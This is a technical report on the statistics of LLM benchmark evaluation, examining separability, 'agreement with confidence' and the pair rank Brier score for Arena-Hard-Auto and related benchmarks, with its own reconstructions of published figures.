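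A correlation of 0.5 seems a reasonable guess. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which implies ρ of about 0.5 if the two models are equally precise. Most of these tests mark answers right or wrong, so the result may not hold exactly for a chat benchmark with a judge. If it does, a gap is significant once it exceeds half the width of one model's interval, whereas separability requires it to exceed the full width.

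If two models each have an interval of ±2.2 points, as is typical of Arena-Hard-Auto, their true scores must differ by 5.7 points for the overlap rule to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. An unpaired test needs a difference of 4.4 points, and a paired test with ρ = 0.5 needs 3.1 points. The overlap rule therefore needs 3.3 times as many prompts as the paired test to detect the same gap (own calculations from Miller's power formula).

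Wang also separated noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. In paired comparisons the second kind was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to pass an unpaired test and by 8 to pass a paired one. If the paired test uses each model's average over many answers to every problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

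Arena-Hard-Auto collects two verdicts on the same answer. It could instead have the model answer each prompt twice and place one answer before the baseline's and the other after it. This would still balance out a preference for one position, and would also average over some of the randomness in the answers. It would require generating a second answer to each prompt, but no more judgments.

### What 190 comparisons imply

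A 5% error rate applies to one comparison, but separability makes many at once. If all 20 models were equally good, 190 tests at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false differences on average. The overlap rule, at a p-value of 0.006, would produce about one. Because readers scan a leaderboard for any gap they can find, this is an argument for the stricter overlap rule, although LMSYS did not make it.

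The simplest formal correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 190 pairs this gives a p-value threshold of 0.00026, or a z of 3.65. Two equally precise models reach almost exactly that z when their 99% intervals just touch, so a cautious reader could use 99% intervals without changing the rest of the method. Widening the printed intervals to 99% reduces the number of separated pairs from 167 to 163 (own count). Most of the separations in the validation study are therefore too large to be accidents of multiple testing.

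A developer comparing a dozen checkpoints from one training run, by contrast, has 66 pairs to compare, and many of the checkpoints may be equally good. If all 66 pairs were equal, the overlap rule would falsely separate about 0.4 of them on average with correct intervals, and about four with intervals 1.5 times too narrow (own calculation). These errors would tend to occur together, because a single checkpoint with a lucky score appears in 11 of the pairs.

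### What raises separability

Two models count as separated if their intervals don't overlap. A benchmark can therefore raise its separability by widening the gaps between scores or by narrowing the intervals.

The length of an interval's arms is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts would halve it. If the scores in the validation study stayed the same, that would raise the number of separated pairs only from 167 to 171 (own count), because the scores in most of the remaining pairs are so close. With unlimited prompts, any two models whose expected scores differ at all would be separated, even if the difference were too small to matter.

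However, more prompts do not always separate models better. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) removed the noisier parts of existing benchmarks and found that the remaining subsets, with fewer than half the questions, distinguished models more reliably than the full sets.

Separability can depend more on the choice of models than on the benchmark itself. The April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6 and Vicuna-33B scored 8.6, so almost any test would separate them. A study that includes many such pairs will report high separability.

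The judge also affects the gaps between scores, so higher separability can be a sign of a better judge. Suppose model A's answers are better than the baseline's on 60% of prompts and model B's on 50%. A judge that always recognises the better answer gives them scores of 60 and 50. A judge that picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time gives them 55 and 50, because it turns some wins into losses and some losses into wins. With 1,000 independent verdicts per model, scores at this level must be more than about 6.2 points apart for their intervals not to overlap, so only the more accurate judge separates A from B (own calculation).

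But a judge can also widen the gaps by giving stronger verdicts. LMSYS found that GPT-4-Turbo punished errors severely, while Claude 3 Opus treated the same errors as minor. Across the nine models LMSYS compared under both judges, scores spanned 55 points with GPT-4-Turbo and 46 with Claude. Arena-Hard-Auto gives strong verdicts triple weight, so harsh judging spreads the scores and, with the released code, narrows the intervals.

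Consistency is a related advantage. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often a judge's verdict fails to reverse when the two answers swap places, and found that this inconsistency correlated at 0.64 with the width of confidence intervals on Arena-Hard-Auto. They treat narrow intervals as a sign of reliable evaluation, which is true only in the sense that the result is repeatable, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

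*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual intervals account for sampling variability but treat the judge as perfectly accurate. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges each gave about 4,000 verdicts on the same nine systems. The Kendall correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.889 to 0.167, so the best judges reversed 2 of the 36 pairs of systems and the worst reversed 15 (own arithmetic). With only nine systems, the study could not establish how much of the disagreement was systematic rather than due to chance.

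### A judge that always picks the longer answer

A benchmark can separate models well without measuring the quality of their answers. As an extreme example, if the judge ignored content and always picked the longer answer, a model's score would be the percentage of prompts on which it wrote more than the baseline, GPT-4-0314, whose answers average 423 tokens.

A rough simulation needs only each model's average answer length, which the leaderboard lists, and an assumption about how much lengths vary from prompt to prompt. This one assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between a model's answer length and the baseline's is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a centre given by the two averages. The ratio would then be within a factor of 1.65 of its typical value on about two thirds of prompts. The four models from the worked example would score as follows, with intervals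 based on 500 independent prompts (own calculation).

| Model | Average tokens | Score from the length judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 583 | 73.9 | 70.1–77.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 552 | 70.3 | 66.3–74.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 505 | 63.8 | 59.6–68.1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 354 | 36.1 | 31.9–40.3 |

This judge separates four of the six pairs, one more than GPT-4-Turbo did, and its intervals are not artificially narrow. If it rated every longer answer "significantly better", the released code would turn 500 prompts into 3,000 rows treated as independent, narrowing the intervals by a factor of √6, and all six pairs would count as separated.

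For the 20 models in the validation study, the same calculation gives about 155 separated pairs out of 190 (82%) with honest intervals and about 175 (92%) with the released code. The first figure is just below AlpacaEval's 83.2%, and the second is above Arena-Hard-Auto's 87.4%. Both would fall if answer lengths varied more than assumed, but would stay far above MT-Bench's 22.6%.

Ranking the models by average response length would give an absurd result. Llama-2-70B-chat, with 595 tokens, would come third of the 20, ahead of Claude 3 Opus with 541. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 11.6 and Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4.

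*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* uses a judge of this kind, called a "verbose policy", to check whether Arena-Hard-Auto merely measures length. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.165, which is good evidence that the benchmark doesn't merely measure length. This evidence comes from comparing two sets of scores, so separability could not have provided it.

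Real judges have milder versions of this bias, which are harder to notice. When Li and colleagues applied style control to remove the credit for length and formatting, the separability of Arena-Hard-Auto went from 87.4% to 86.8%, a difference of one pair. The metric barely changed, even though it matters a good deal to a developer whether a model's score includes credit for style. Judges weaker than GPT-4-Turbo also separated more than 80% of the pairs.

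### The case for separability

Li and colleagues measured separability because developers need to compare models of similar quality, such as checkpoints from the same training run. They meant it to be used alongside other metrics. The length judge is a reason not to quote separability alone, but it doesn't refute their framework, because that judge would do badly on the two metrics that use human votes.

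Separability is least sensitive for comparing checkpoints, the case Li and colleagues chose to justify it. Wang's objection to giving each model one error bar applies here. Two checkpoints may give similar answers to each other and very different ones from the baseline. Each score is then noisy because it measures a comparison with the baseline. The difference between the checkpoints is much more precise, but separability uses only the noisy scores.

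Wang compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One run scored higher throughout on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference between them. A paired bootstrap gave a z of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

The validation study did not test checkpoints from one training run, but it did include three pairs of successive versions of a model, which are the closest substitute. The intervals separate GPT-4-0314 from GPT-4-0613 and the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from each other, but not Claude 2.0 from Claude 2.1 (own count). Separating two of the three pairs is encouraging, though commercial releases months apart probably differ more than neighbouring checkpoints do.

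It is also unclear how high separability should be. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* presents it as impressive that Arena-Hard-Auto separates more pairs than Chatbot Arena (87.4% to 85.8%). But LMSYS had argued in its blog post that a good benchmark should show uncertainty when models really are similar, so the three extra pairs could reflect either greater precision or overconfidence. Chatbot Arena's figure is not an upper limit either, since more votes would separate more pairs there too.

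### Signal-to-noise ratio and decisiveness

Heineman and colleagues proposed the signal-to-noise ratio, which has a similar purpose, for developers who train small models to decide how to train a large one. The signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

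Unlike separability, this ratio has no cut-off at which a pair starts to count. It also leaves out the scores between the highest and the lowest. Five models with scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 have the same signal as five with scores of 10, 50, 50, 50 and 90. With intervals of ±3 points, separability would be 100% for the first group and 70% for the second (own example). Heineman and colleagues wanted to measure how widely and evenly scores are distributed, but their formula measures only the width. They tried about 20 alternatives and kept this one because it predicted best.

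The two measures also include different kinds of noise. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so variation between checkpoints leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. A bootstrap over prompts includes that noise but leaves out variation between checkpoints. To tell whether one training recipe is better than another, a developer needs to account for both kinds of noise.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether their signal-to-noise ratio predicts something useful. They took models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked how often a benchmark ranked two small models in the same order as the corresponding large ones. Across benchmarks, this rate correlated at 0.79 with the ratio, but had little correlation with signal alone or noise alone. No comparable test exists for separability. However, their test only compares a benchmark with itself at a larger scale,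 so a benchmark that favors long answers could pass it easily if the training text that makes small models wordy does the same to large ones.

*JuStRank* by Gera and colleagues (2024) uses human votes to measure a judge's decisiveness, which is how extreme its win rates between models are compared with people's. Suppose people would prefer one model to the baseline 55% of the time and another 51%. A judge that triples every gap in Bradley-Terry strength would report 65% and 53%. With 1,000 independent verdicts per model, the intervals around the human win rates would overlap, but those around the judge's would not (own calculation).

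The decisive judge still ranks the two models correctly, so a developer who only wants to pick the better one may welcome the wider gap. But anyone who reads the 65% as a forecast of how often people will prefer the model will find it too high. Kargi and Salinas found this kind of exaggeration in their judges' ratings, and it would register as an improvement in separability.

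## Agreement with confidence: two definitions and what they reward

A judge that always picks the longer answer can achieve high separability, because that metric ignores the human ranking. Agreement with confidence compares a benchmark with the human ranking by scoring each pair of models +1, −1 or 0 and averaging the scores. The Arena-Hard team published two versions of this metric, which differ in how they treat pairs whose order is undecided in the human ranking, and the scores in the team's paper do not match the definition given there.

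### The two definitions

Let r be the number of pairs that both sides separate in the same order (right), w the number they separate in opposite orders (wrong), H the number of pairs the human reference separates, and N the number of all pairs. In the April 2024 blog post, LMSYS considered only pairs "which B can separate with confidence", where B is the reference. Agreement is then

(r − w) / H

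Two months later, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* gave a pair 0 if either side cannot separate it, and averaged over "all unique model pairs", which makes it

(r − w) / N

Suppose voters rank four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, with B and C too close to separate. On the benchmark A scores 60, C 50, D 47 and B 40, each with an interval of ±2.

| Pair | Reference | Benchmark | Value |
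|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A higher | A higher | +1 |
| A, C | A higher | A higher | +1 |
| A, D | A higher | A higher | +1 |
| B, C | undecided | C higher | 0, or left out |
| B, D | B higher | D higher | −1 |
| C, D | C higher | undecided | 0 |

The values add up to 2. The blog post's definition divides this sum by the number of pairs that the reference separates, which is five, and gives 0.40. The paper's definition divides it by the total number of pairs, which is six, and gives 0.33.

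Within one study, the choice of definition hardly matters, because switching multiplies every benchmark's score by the same factor, H/N. It does matter when comparing studies. Under the paper's definition, a reference with few votes lowers every score, and even a perfect benchmark cannot reach 1 unless the reference separates every pair. Under the blog post's definition, nearly any benchmark would score close to 1 against a reference with few votes, because that reference separates only models that are far apart, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Vicuna-33B.

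### Which definition produced the published figures

Under the paper's definition, a pair counts +1 only if the benchmark and the reference both order it confidently, so agreement cannot be higher than the separability of either. Chatbot Arena, the reference, had a separability of 85.8%, but the paper reports an agreement of 89.1% for Arena-Hard-Auto in its June version and 90.9% in its October version. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, but its published agreement is 26.1%. These agreement figures are impossible under the paper's definition but possible under the blog post's.

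We can also roughly estimate from the percentages how many pairs went into them. Since r and w are whole numbers, each agreement score must be a whole number divided by the number of pairs. The table below shows this report's reconstruction of the counts, which reproduces the published figures to the last printed digit.

| Published figures | Agreement (%) | r − w | Pairs in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
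| June 2024, main comparison | 89.1, 81.2, 26.1 | 147, 134, 43 | 165 |
| October 2024, main comparison | 90.9, 82.5, 26.6 | 140, 127, 41 or 130, 118, 38 | 154 or 143 |
| October 2024, style-controlled reference | 98.6, 94.4, 83.8, 30.3 | 140, 134, 119, 43 | 142 |
| October 2024, WildChat prompts | 88.6, 36.4 | 39, 16 | 44 |
| October 2024, prompts chosen by Llama-3-70B | 86.0, 55.8, 58.1, 88.4 | 37, 24, 25, 38 | 43 |

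The first three rows cover 20 models, or 190 pairs, and the last two cover ten models, or 45 pairs. The paper does not give the number of models for the WildChat test, but only ten would fit its separability figures. None of the 16 agreement scores corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 190 or 45. Rounding does not explain the mismatch, because the Kendall coefficients in the October tables all fit 190 pairs. For example, the 80.0% for Arena-Hard-Auto is 152/190.

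For the style-controlled figures, 142 is the only number of pairs between 100 and 190 that fits all four scores. The June figures fit either 138 or 165, and 165 is much closer to the 163 pairs implied by Chatbot Arena's separability of 85.8%. The remaining difference of two may be because LMSYS drew new bootstrap samples for the reference between the two calculations. The June scores for other judges mostly fit 165 as well, but the 65.6% for Llama-3-70B does not, so the set of pairs may have varied slightly.

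LMArena's project description links to an online notebook containing the code for the metrics. The counts above come from rounded percentages rather than the notebook, so they show which definition fits the figures but not how the code works. The project description refers readers to the paper for the definition, but applying the paper's definition to the same data gives lower scores than the published ones (own arithmetic).

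| June 2024 | Over 165 pairs, as published | Over all 190 pairs, as defined in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | 81.2% | 70.5% |
| MT-Bench | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The paper's text gives MT-Bench's agreement as 22.6%, which is its separability. This is probably a slip, since the April blog post has the same number next to the other definition of agreement. But the paper's definition would also produce 22.6% from the June data, so this is the one agreement score that matches the paper's wording.

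The counts also help explain why all three benchmarks scored higher in October than in June. The number of pairs the reference separated fell from 165 to 154 or 143. Arena-Hard-Auto's net count of correctly ordered pairs fell from 147 to 140 or 130, but its score rose because the number of separated pairs fell by a larger proportion. Under the paper's definition, the score would have fallen from 77.4% to 73.7% or 68.4% (own calculation).

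The October table comparing judges mixes old and new figures. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* updated GPT-4-Turbo's agreement to 90.9% but left the other judges' scores as they were in June. GPT-4-Turbo therefore appears to be 0.6 points behind the combined judge's 91.5%, but the gap in June, when the scores were comparable, was 2.4 points, or four pairs.

### Coverage and errors

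A low agreement score can mean that a benchmark orders many pairs wrongly or that it leaves many undecided. To tell these apart, define coverage as the share of the reference's separated pairs that the benchmark also separates, and the error rate as the share of those pairs that it puts in the wrong order:

coverage = (r + w) / H

error rate = w / (r + w)

The blog post's version of agreement is then

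agreement = coverage × (1 − 2 × error rate)

In the example with four models, the benchmark covers four of the five pairs and gets one of the four wrong. Its agreement is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, as before.

MT-Bench is the clearest case in the published results. It separated 43 of the 190 pairs, and its agreement of 26.1% corresponds to a net count of 43 out of 165, which is possible only if all 43 pairs are right. On this reading, MT-Bench made no confident errors in June, and its low score is entirely due to wide intervals. The style-controlled comparison also gives a net count of 43, out of 142. In October's main comparison the count is 41 or 38, which may mean that MT-Bench made an error or two, or that the new reference no longer separates some of the pairs.

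The number of errors is less certain for the other benchmarks. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166 pairs, and its net count was 147. Its score of 89.1% fits anything from 147 pairs ordered correctly and none wrongly to 156 correctly and nine wrongly. The next table shows the possible ranges (own calculations, assuming that separability and agreement used the same intervals).

| | Agreement | Coverage | Confident errors | Error rate |
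|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 89.1% | 89–100% | 0–9 | 0–5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | 81.2% | 81–96% | 0–12 | 0–8% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, Claude 3 Opus as judge | 66.7% | 81–96% | 12–24 | 9–15% |
| MT-Bench | 26.1% | 26% | 0 | 0% |
| 250 random WildChat prompts (ten models) | 36.4% | 77% | 9 | 26% |

The random WildChat prompts score higher than MT-Bench on agreement with confidence, even though more than a quarter of their confident orderings of model pairs were wrong and none of MT-Bench's were. This isn't a strict comparison, because the two tests used different numbers of models. But Arena-Hard-Auto with Claude as the judge used the same 20 models as MT-Bench, and it scored 40 points higher despite confidently putting at least 12 pairs in the wrong order.

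Whether that ranking is right depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants a rough order of 20 models may accept 12 wrongly ordered pairs to get more than 120 correct ones. A developer choosing which of two checkpoints to release could reasonably prefer a benchmark that usually doesn't separate two models but orders them correctly when it does.

Confident errors also tend to cluster, as false separations do. LMSYS was surprised that Claude, as judge, rated several open models, and even a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, above GPT-4-0613. One model's low score can put several pairs in the wrong order, so twelve errors aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence against a judge. It would help to know which models the errors involve.

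A high score limits how many pairs the benchmark can get confidently wrong. Since r + w cannot exceed H, the wrong pairs can make up at most (1 − agreement)/2 of the pairs that the reference separates. This limit is 0.7%, or one pair in 142, for a score of 98.6%, and 37% for a score of 26.1%. Agreement is a good summary when it is close to 1, but a score in the middle of the range is a poor guide to how often the benchmark is confidently wrong.

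### Why guessing pays

Suppose that a benchmark's scores favour one order for a pair, but its intervals overlap. If this order has a probability p of matching the reference, counting it as confident would earn +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, or on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An undecided pair scores 0, so a confident guess raises the expected score whenever p, the probability that the guess is correct, is above one half. A benchmark that reports accurate 95% intervals misses this gain on every pair it leaves undecided even though p is above one half.

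A developer chooses how to calculate the confidence intervals, but does not decide separately for each pair whether to be confident. Making the intervals too narrow turns undecided pairs into confident ones, which raises agreement as long as most of those pairs are ordered correctly.

If MT-Bench had been published without error bars and every printed order had counted as confident, its agreement would have risen from 26.6% to at least 52% (own calculation). Its Kendall coefficient in October was 64.2%, which corresponds to 34 reversed pairs out of 190 if no scores were tied. The 52% minimum holds even if all 34 reversed pairs were among those the reference separates.

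The same incentive applies to Arena-Hard-Auto, whose released code makes the intervals too narrow. Widening them by half would remove about eight of its separated pairs. Even if all eight were correct, its net count would be about 139, still ahead of AlpacaEval's 134 (own arithmetic). Its lead in agreement is therefore safer than its lead in separability, which the same correction could eliminate. Doubling the width could eliminate the lead in agreement too.

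A larger penalty for errors would discourage guessing. If an error cost c points instead of one, a confident order would pay only when

p > c / (1 + c)

For a threshold of 95%, the penalty c would have to be 19. Arena-Hard-Auto's score would then be 89% if it made no confident errors in June and −9% if it made nine (own calculation). The usual score does not show how wide this range is. But the range also counts against the heavier penalty, because a few pairs would determine the result, and some of those might be errors in the reference.

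### Pairs that the reference leaves undecided

Neither definition penalises a benchmark for confidently ordering two models that voters do not separate, or rewards it for giving them overlapping confidence intervals. The blog post's version leaves such pairs out, and the paper's version scores them 0 whatever the benchmark's result.

In the style-controlled comparison, the reference separated 142 of the 190 pairs and left 48 undecided. Arena-Hard-Auto with style control separated 165 pairs, so it must have separated at least 23 that the reference left undecided. Its agreement of 98.6% is consistent with either 23 or 25 such pairs (own calculation). Its score would have been the same if it had separated none of those 48 pairs.

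One reason to ignore these pairs is that an overlap in the reference does not prove that two models are equally good. There may be too few votes to tell, and the benchmark may be right about which is better. Counting its order as an error would then penalize it for being more precise than the reference. But ignoring them means that agreement with confidence cannot test whether a benchmark shows uncertainty about similar models, as LMSYS wanted.

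Reference rankings now make this uncertainty easier to see. Beside each model's rank, Arena prints a rank spread, the range of positions the model could hold given all the confidence intervals. Readers can see that the order of two models with overlapping intervals is provisional. A validation study could report in its own figure how many of these pairs the benchmark separates, without counting them for or against the benchmark.

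### How the threshold makes scores jump

A pair's value changes abruptly when its two intervals stop overlapping. The average covers 165 pairs, so each such change moves agreement by about 0.6 points, even if the intervals shift only slightly.

Whether two models' confidence intervals overlap can change from one bootstrap to another. The intervals of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Tulu-2-DPO-70B overlapped in April 2024 but not in the November leaderboard in LMArena's project description. GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301, which scored 0.3 points more than Gemini, did not overlap with Tulu in April but did in November, though its score stayed the same (own comparison of the printed intervals).

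| | Lower end, April | Separated from Tulu? | Lower end, November | Separated from Tulu? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 | 16.4 | Yes | 16.2 | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.1 | No | 16.6 | Yes |

Tulu's interval ended at 16.2 in April and 16.3 in November. The two other models traded places, and in November only the higher-scoring one overlapped with Tulu. If voters separate both models from Tulu in the same order, the changes cancel out in the total, but this is not guaranteed in general.

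The threshold is also higher than its name suggests. If two models have equally precise scores and independent errors, their 95% intervals just touch when the estimated probability that one is better is 99.7% (own calculation). A benchmark that gives one model a 99% chance of being better than another is therefore treated as not separating them. At 99.8% or any higher probability, it gets full credit, or a full penalty if the reference disagrees.

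Under the blog post's definition, a pair joins the average when new votes push it past the reference's threshold for separation. The agreement score of a benchmark that had left the pair undecided then falls, even though the benchmark's own scores have not changed. This may be appropriate, since the benchmark did not detect a difference that people saw, but it means that agreement scores from different dates are averages over different pairs.

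### Kendall's coefficient and pairwise accuracy

Kendall's coefficient is the closest relative of agreement with confidence. The paper's definition of agreement is Kendall's coefficient with every overlapping pair counted as a tie. The blog post's definition corresponds in the same way to Somers' D, an older statistic that leaves out pairs tied in one of the two rankings. (The analogy is loose, because overlap is not like an ordinary tie. A can overlap with B and B with C while A and C are separate.)

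Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, contains the same information as Kendall's coefficient when there are no ties:

accuracy = (1 + Kendall's coefficient) / 2

For the October comparison, this gives 90.0% for Arena-Hard-Auto, 88.9% for AlpacaEval and 82.1% for MT-Bench (own arithmetic). Both statistics treat every printed order as a real difference between the models. In the four-model example, Kendall's coefficient is also 0.33, but for a different reason. It counts the order of C and D as right, although the benchmark could not separate them, and counts the order of B and C as wrong, although the human votes did not separate that pair.

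The treatment of uncertain pairs can considerably affect how a benchmark is judged. The Kendall coefficient of 93.7% for Arena-Hard-Auto with style control implies six reversed pairs. Its agreement of 98.6% allows at most one confident error, so at least five of the six reversals involved models that the benchmark, the voters or both could not separate (own calculation). A developer has little reason to worry about those reversals, so agreement is the more useful statistic here. For MT-Bench, Kendall's coefficient is more informative about the order of the models, because agreement gives no credit for the many pairs that MT-Bench ordered correctly but without confidence.

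Another kind of pairwise accuracy compares individual votes instead of whole models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used it to test reward models, which score answers to guide another model's training. They took 16,038 human votes on answers from 20 models, left out ties, and counted how often the reward model preferred the same answer as the voter. They also calculated Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients and the three Arena-Hard metrics for the resulting rankings of the 20 models.

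Accuracy on votes and agreement on model pairs measure different things. A reward model that often differs from individual voters can still rank the 20 models correctly if its errors average out over thousands of answers. But during training it scores one answer at a time, so its accuracy on individual answers matters even if its overall ranking is correct. Frick and colleagues cite Arena-Hard-Auto for their agreement metric without restating the formula, so their scores can be compared with its published 89.1% only if both use the same kind of denominator.

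### Reporting coverage and the error rate separately

The simplest remedy is to publish coverage and the error rate separately. Researchers who study classifiers that may decline to answer already report both. Every validation study has the necessary counts, so this would require no new data. Reporting both would also remove the need to decide how many undecided pairs are as bad as one wrong pair, which depends on what the reader wants the benchmark for.

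In a later study, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) built a set of 1,573 prompts in several languages, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. They compared it with Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval on ten models. Their Chatbot Arena reference separated all 45 pairs of models, so the two definitions of agreement give the same result and every count can be calculated exactly from the published percentages (own reconstruction).

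| | Agreement | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific set | 84.4% | 84.4% | 38 | 0 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 75.5% | 80.0% | 35 | 1 | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | 64.4% | 73.3% | 31 | 2 | 12 |

Raju and colleagues describe their set's agreement as 9% better than Arena-Hard-Auto's. By the counts, half of this lead comes from two extra separated pairs and half from one avoided error. With ten models, making no errors rather than one is weak evidence that a benchmark is more accurate.

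Raju and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of only 0.187 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena, which is inconsistent with these counts. If at least 35 of the 45 pairs are in the right order, the coefficient for ten models cannot be below 0.39 (own calculation, from a known inequality between Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients), so either the correlation or one of the other two figures, both percentages, must be wrong.

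## The pair rank Brier score: forecasting which model people prefer

Agreement with confidence gives a benchmark a higher score for reporting high confidence in any order that is more likely right than wrong. The pair rank Brier score is meant to remove that incentive. Using an idea from weather forecasting, it treats the order of each pair of models as a forecast with a probability, and penalizes an error more when the probability given to the wrong order was higher.

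### Brier's score for rain forecasts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade forecasters without tempting them to "play the system". Under the existing schemes, a forecaster often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier's solution was to have forecasters state probabilities and to charge them the squared error. For N yes-or-no events, with forecast probabilities f and outcomes o coded 1 or 0, the usual modern form is

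B = (1/N) · Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.21, and forecasting 20% every day would have scored 0.22.

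The score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe. If the true chance of rain is q and the forecast is f, the expected loss is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals q. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Agreement with confidence would have rewarded the 100% forecast.

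### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Let fₖ be the probability in group k, nₖ the number of forecasts in it, oₖ the share of them in which the event happened, and ō the overall share. Then

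B = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is calibration, which meteorologists call reliability. It is zero if the event happens on 70% of the occasions given a 70% chance, and likewise for every other forecast probability. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time.

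The second term, resolution, lowers the score. It is large if the forecasts sort the occasions into groups with very different outcomes. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on how often the event happens.

Siegert shows that the calibration term is exactly the amount by which the score would fall if every forecast were replaced by the observed frequency in its group. A forecaster with good records of past results can make roughly this correction. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can fix poor calibration but cannot improve resolution.

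For pairs of models, the event is "model i ranks below model j", and the choice of which model to call i is arbitrary. Counting each pair in both orders leaves the score unchanged and makes the event happen exactly half the time, so the uncertainty term is 0.25. Forecasting 50% for every pair also scores 0.25. Guessing each order at random with complete certainty would score 0.5 on average.

### From bootstrap scores to a loss

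The appendix of *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* builds the forecasts from the same bootstrap that produces the confidence intervals. For each model, it takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the resampled scores and treats those scores as normally distributed. The authors found this a good approximation in their experiments, and they suggest counting the resampled scores directly where it fails. If the errors of two models are independent, the forecast probability that i scores below j is

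P = Φ((μⱼ − μᵢ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outcome O is 1 if i has the lower Bradley-Terry strength in the reference ranking and 0 otherwise. The pair rank Brier score is the mean of (P − O)² over all pairs.

GPT-4-0613 and Qwen1.5-72B scored 37.9 and 36.1 on the April 2024 leaderboard from LMSYS. Their intervals imply standard errors of 1.07 and 1.20, so the standard error of the gap is 1.61. The gap of 1.8 points is 1.12 standard errors, so the forecast probability that voters rank GPT-4-0613 higher is Φ(1.12), or 0.87. The pair's Brier score is 0.13², or 0.02, if they do and 0.87², or 0.75, if they rank it lower. The table adds a clear case and a near-tie (own calculations).

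| Pair, higher score first | Scores | Forecast that the first is better | Loss if voters agree | Loss if they disagree | Implied win rate of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.4, 46.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 63% |
| GPT-4-0613, Qwen1.5-72B | 37.9, 36.1 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 52% |
| GPT-4-0613, Mistral Large | 37.9, 37.7 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 50% |

Agreement with confidence would give the last two pairs the same value, 0, because their intervals overlap. The Brier score distinguishes between them, and the near-tie's score is almost the same whichever model people prefer.

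The pair rank Brier score also changes the incentive to report narrow intervals. If the intervals of GPT-4-0613 and Qwen were 1.5 times as wide, the forecast would drop from 0.87 to 0.77. The loss would then rise by 0.035 if the predicted order is right and fall by 0.158 if it is wrong, so the wider intervals would score better if the order is wrong for more than about 18% of such pairs (own calculation).

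### What the forecast probability means

The forecast of 1.00 for Claude 3 Opus over Claude 3 Sonnet is the probability that Opus would still have the higher average score if the benchmark had drawn a different sample of similar prompts. Opus can have a forecast this high and still lose many individual comparisons. The last column of the table converts the two scores into a win rate with the Bradley-Terry formula, and by that estimate the judge would prefer Opus to Sonnet in only 63% of comparisons.

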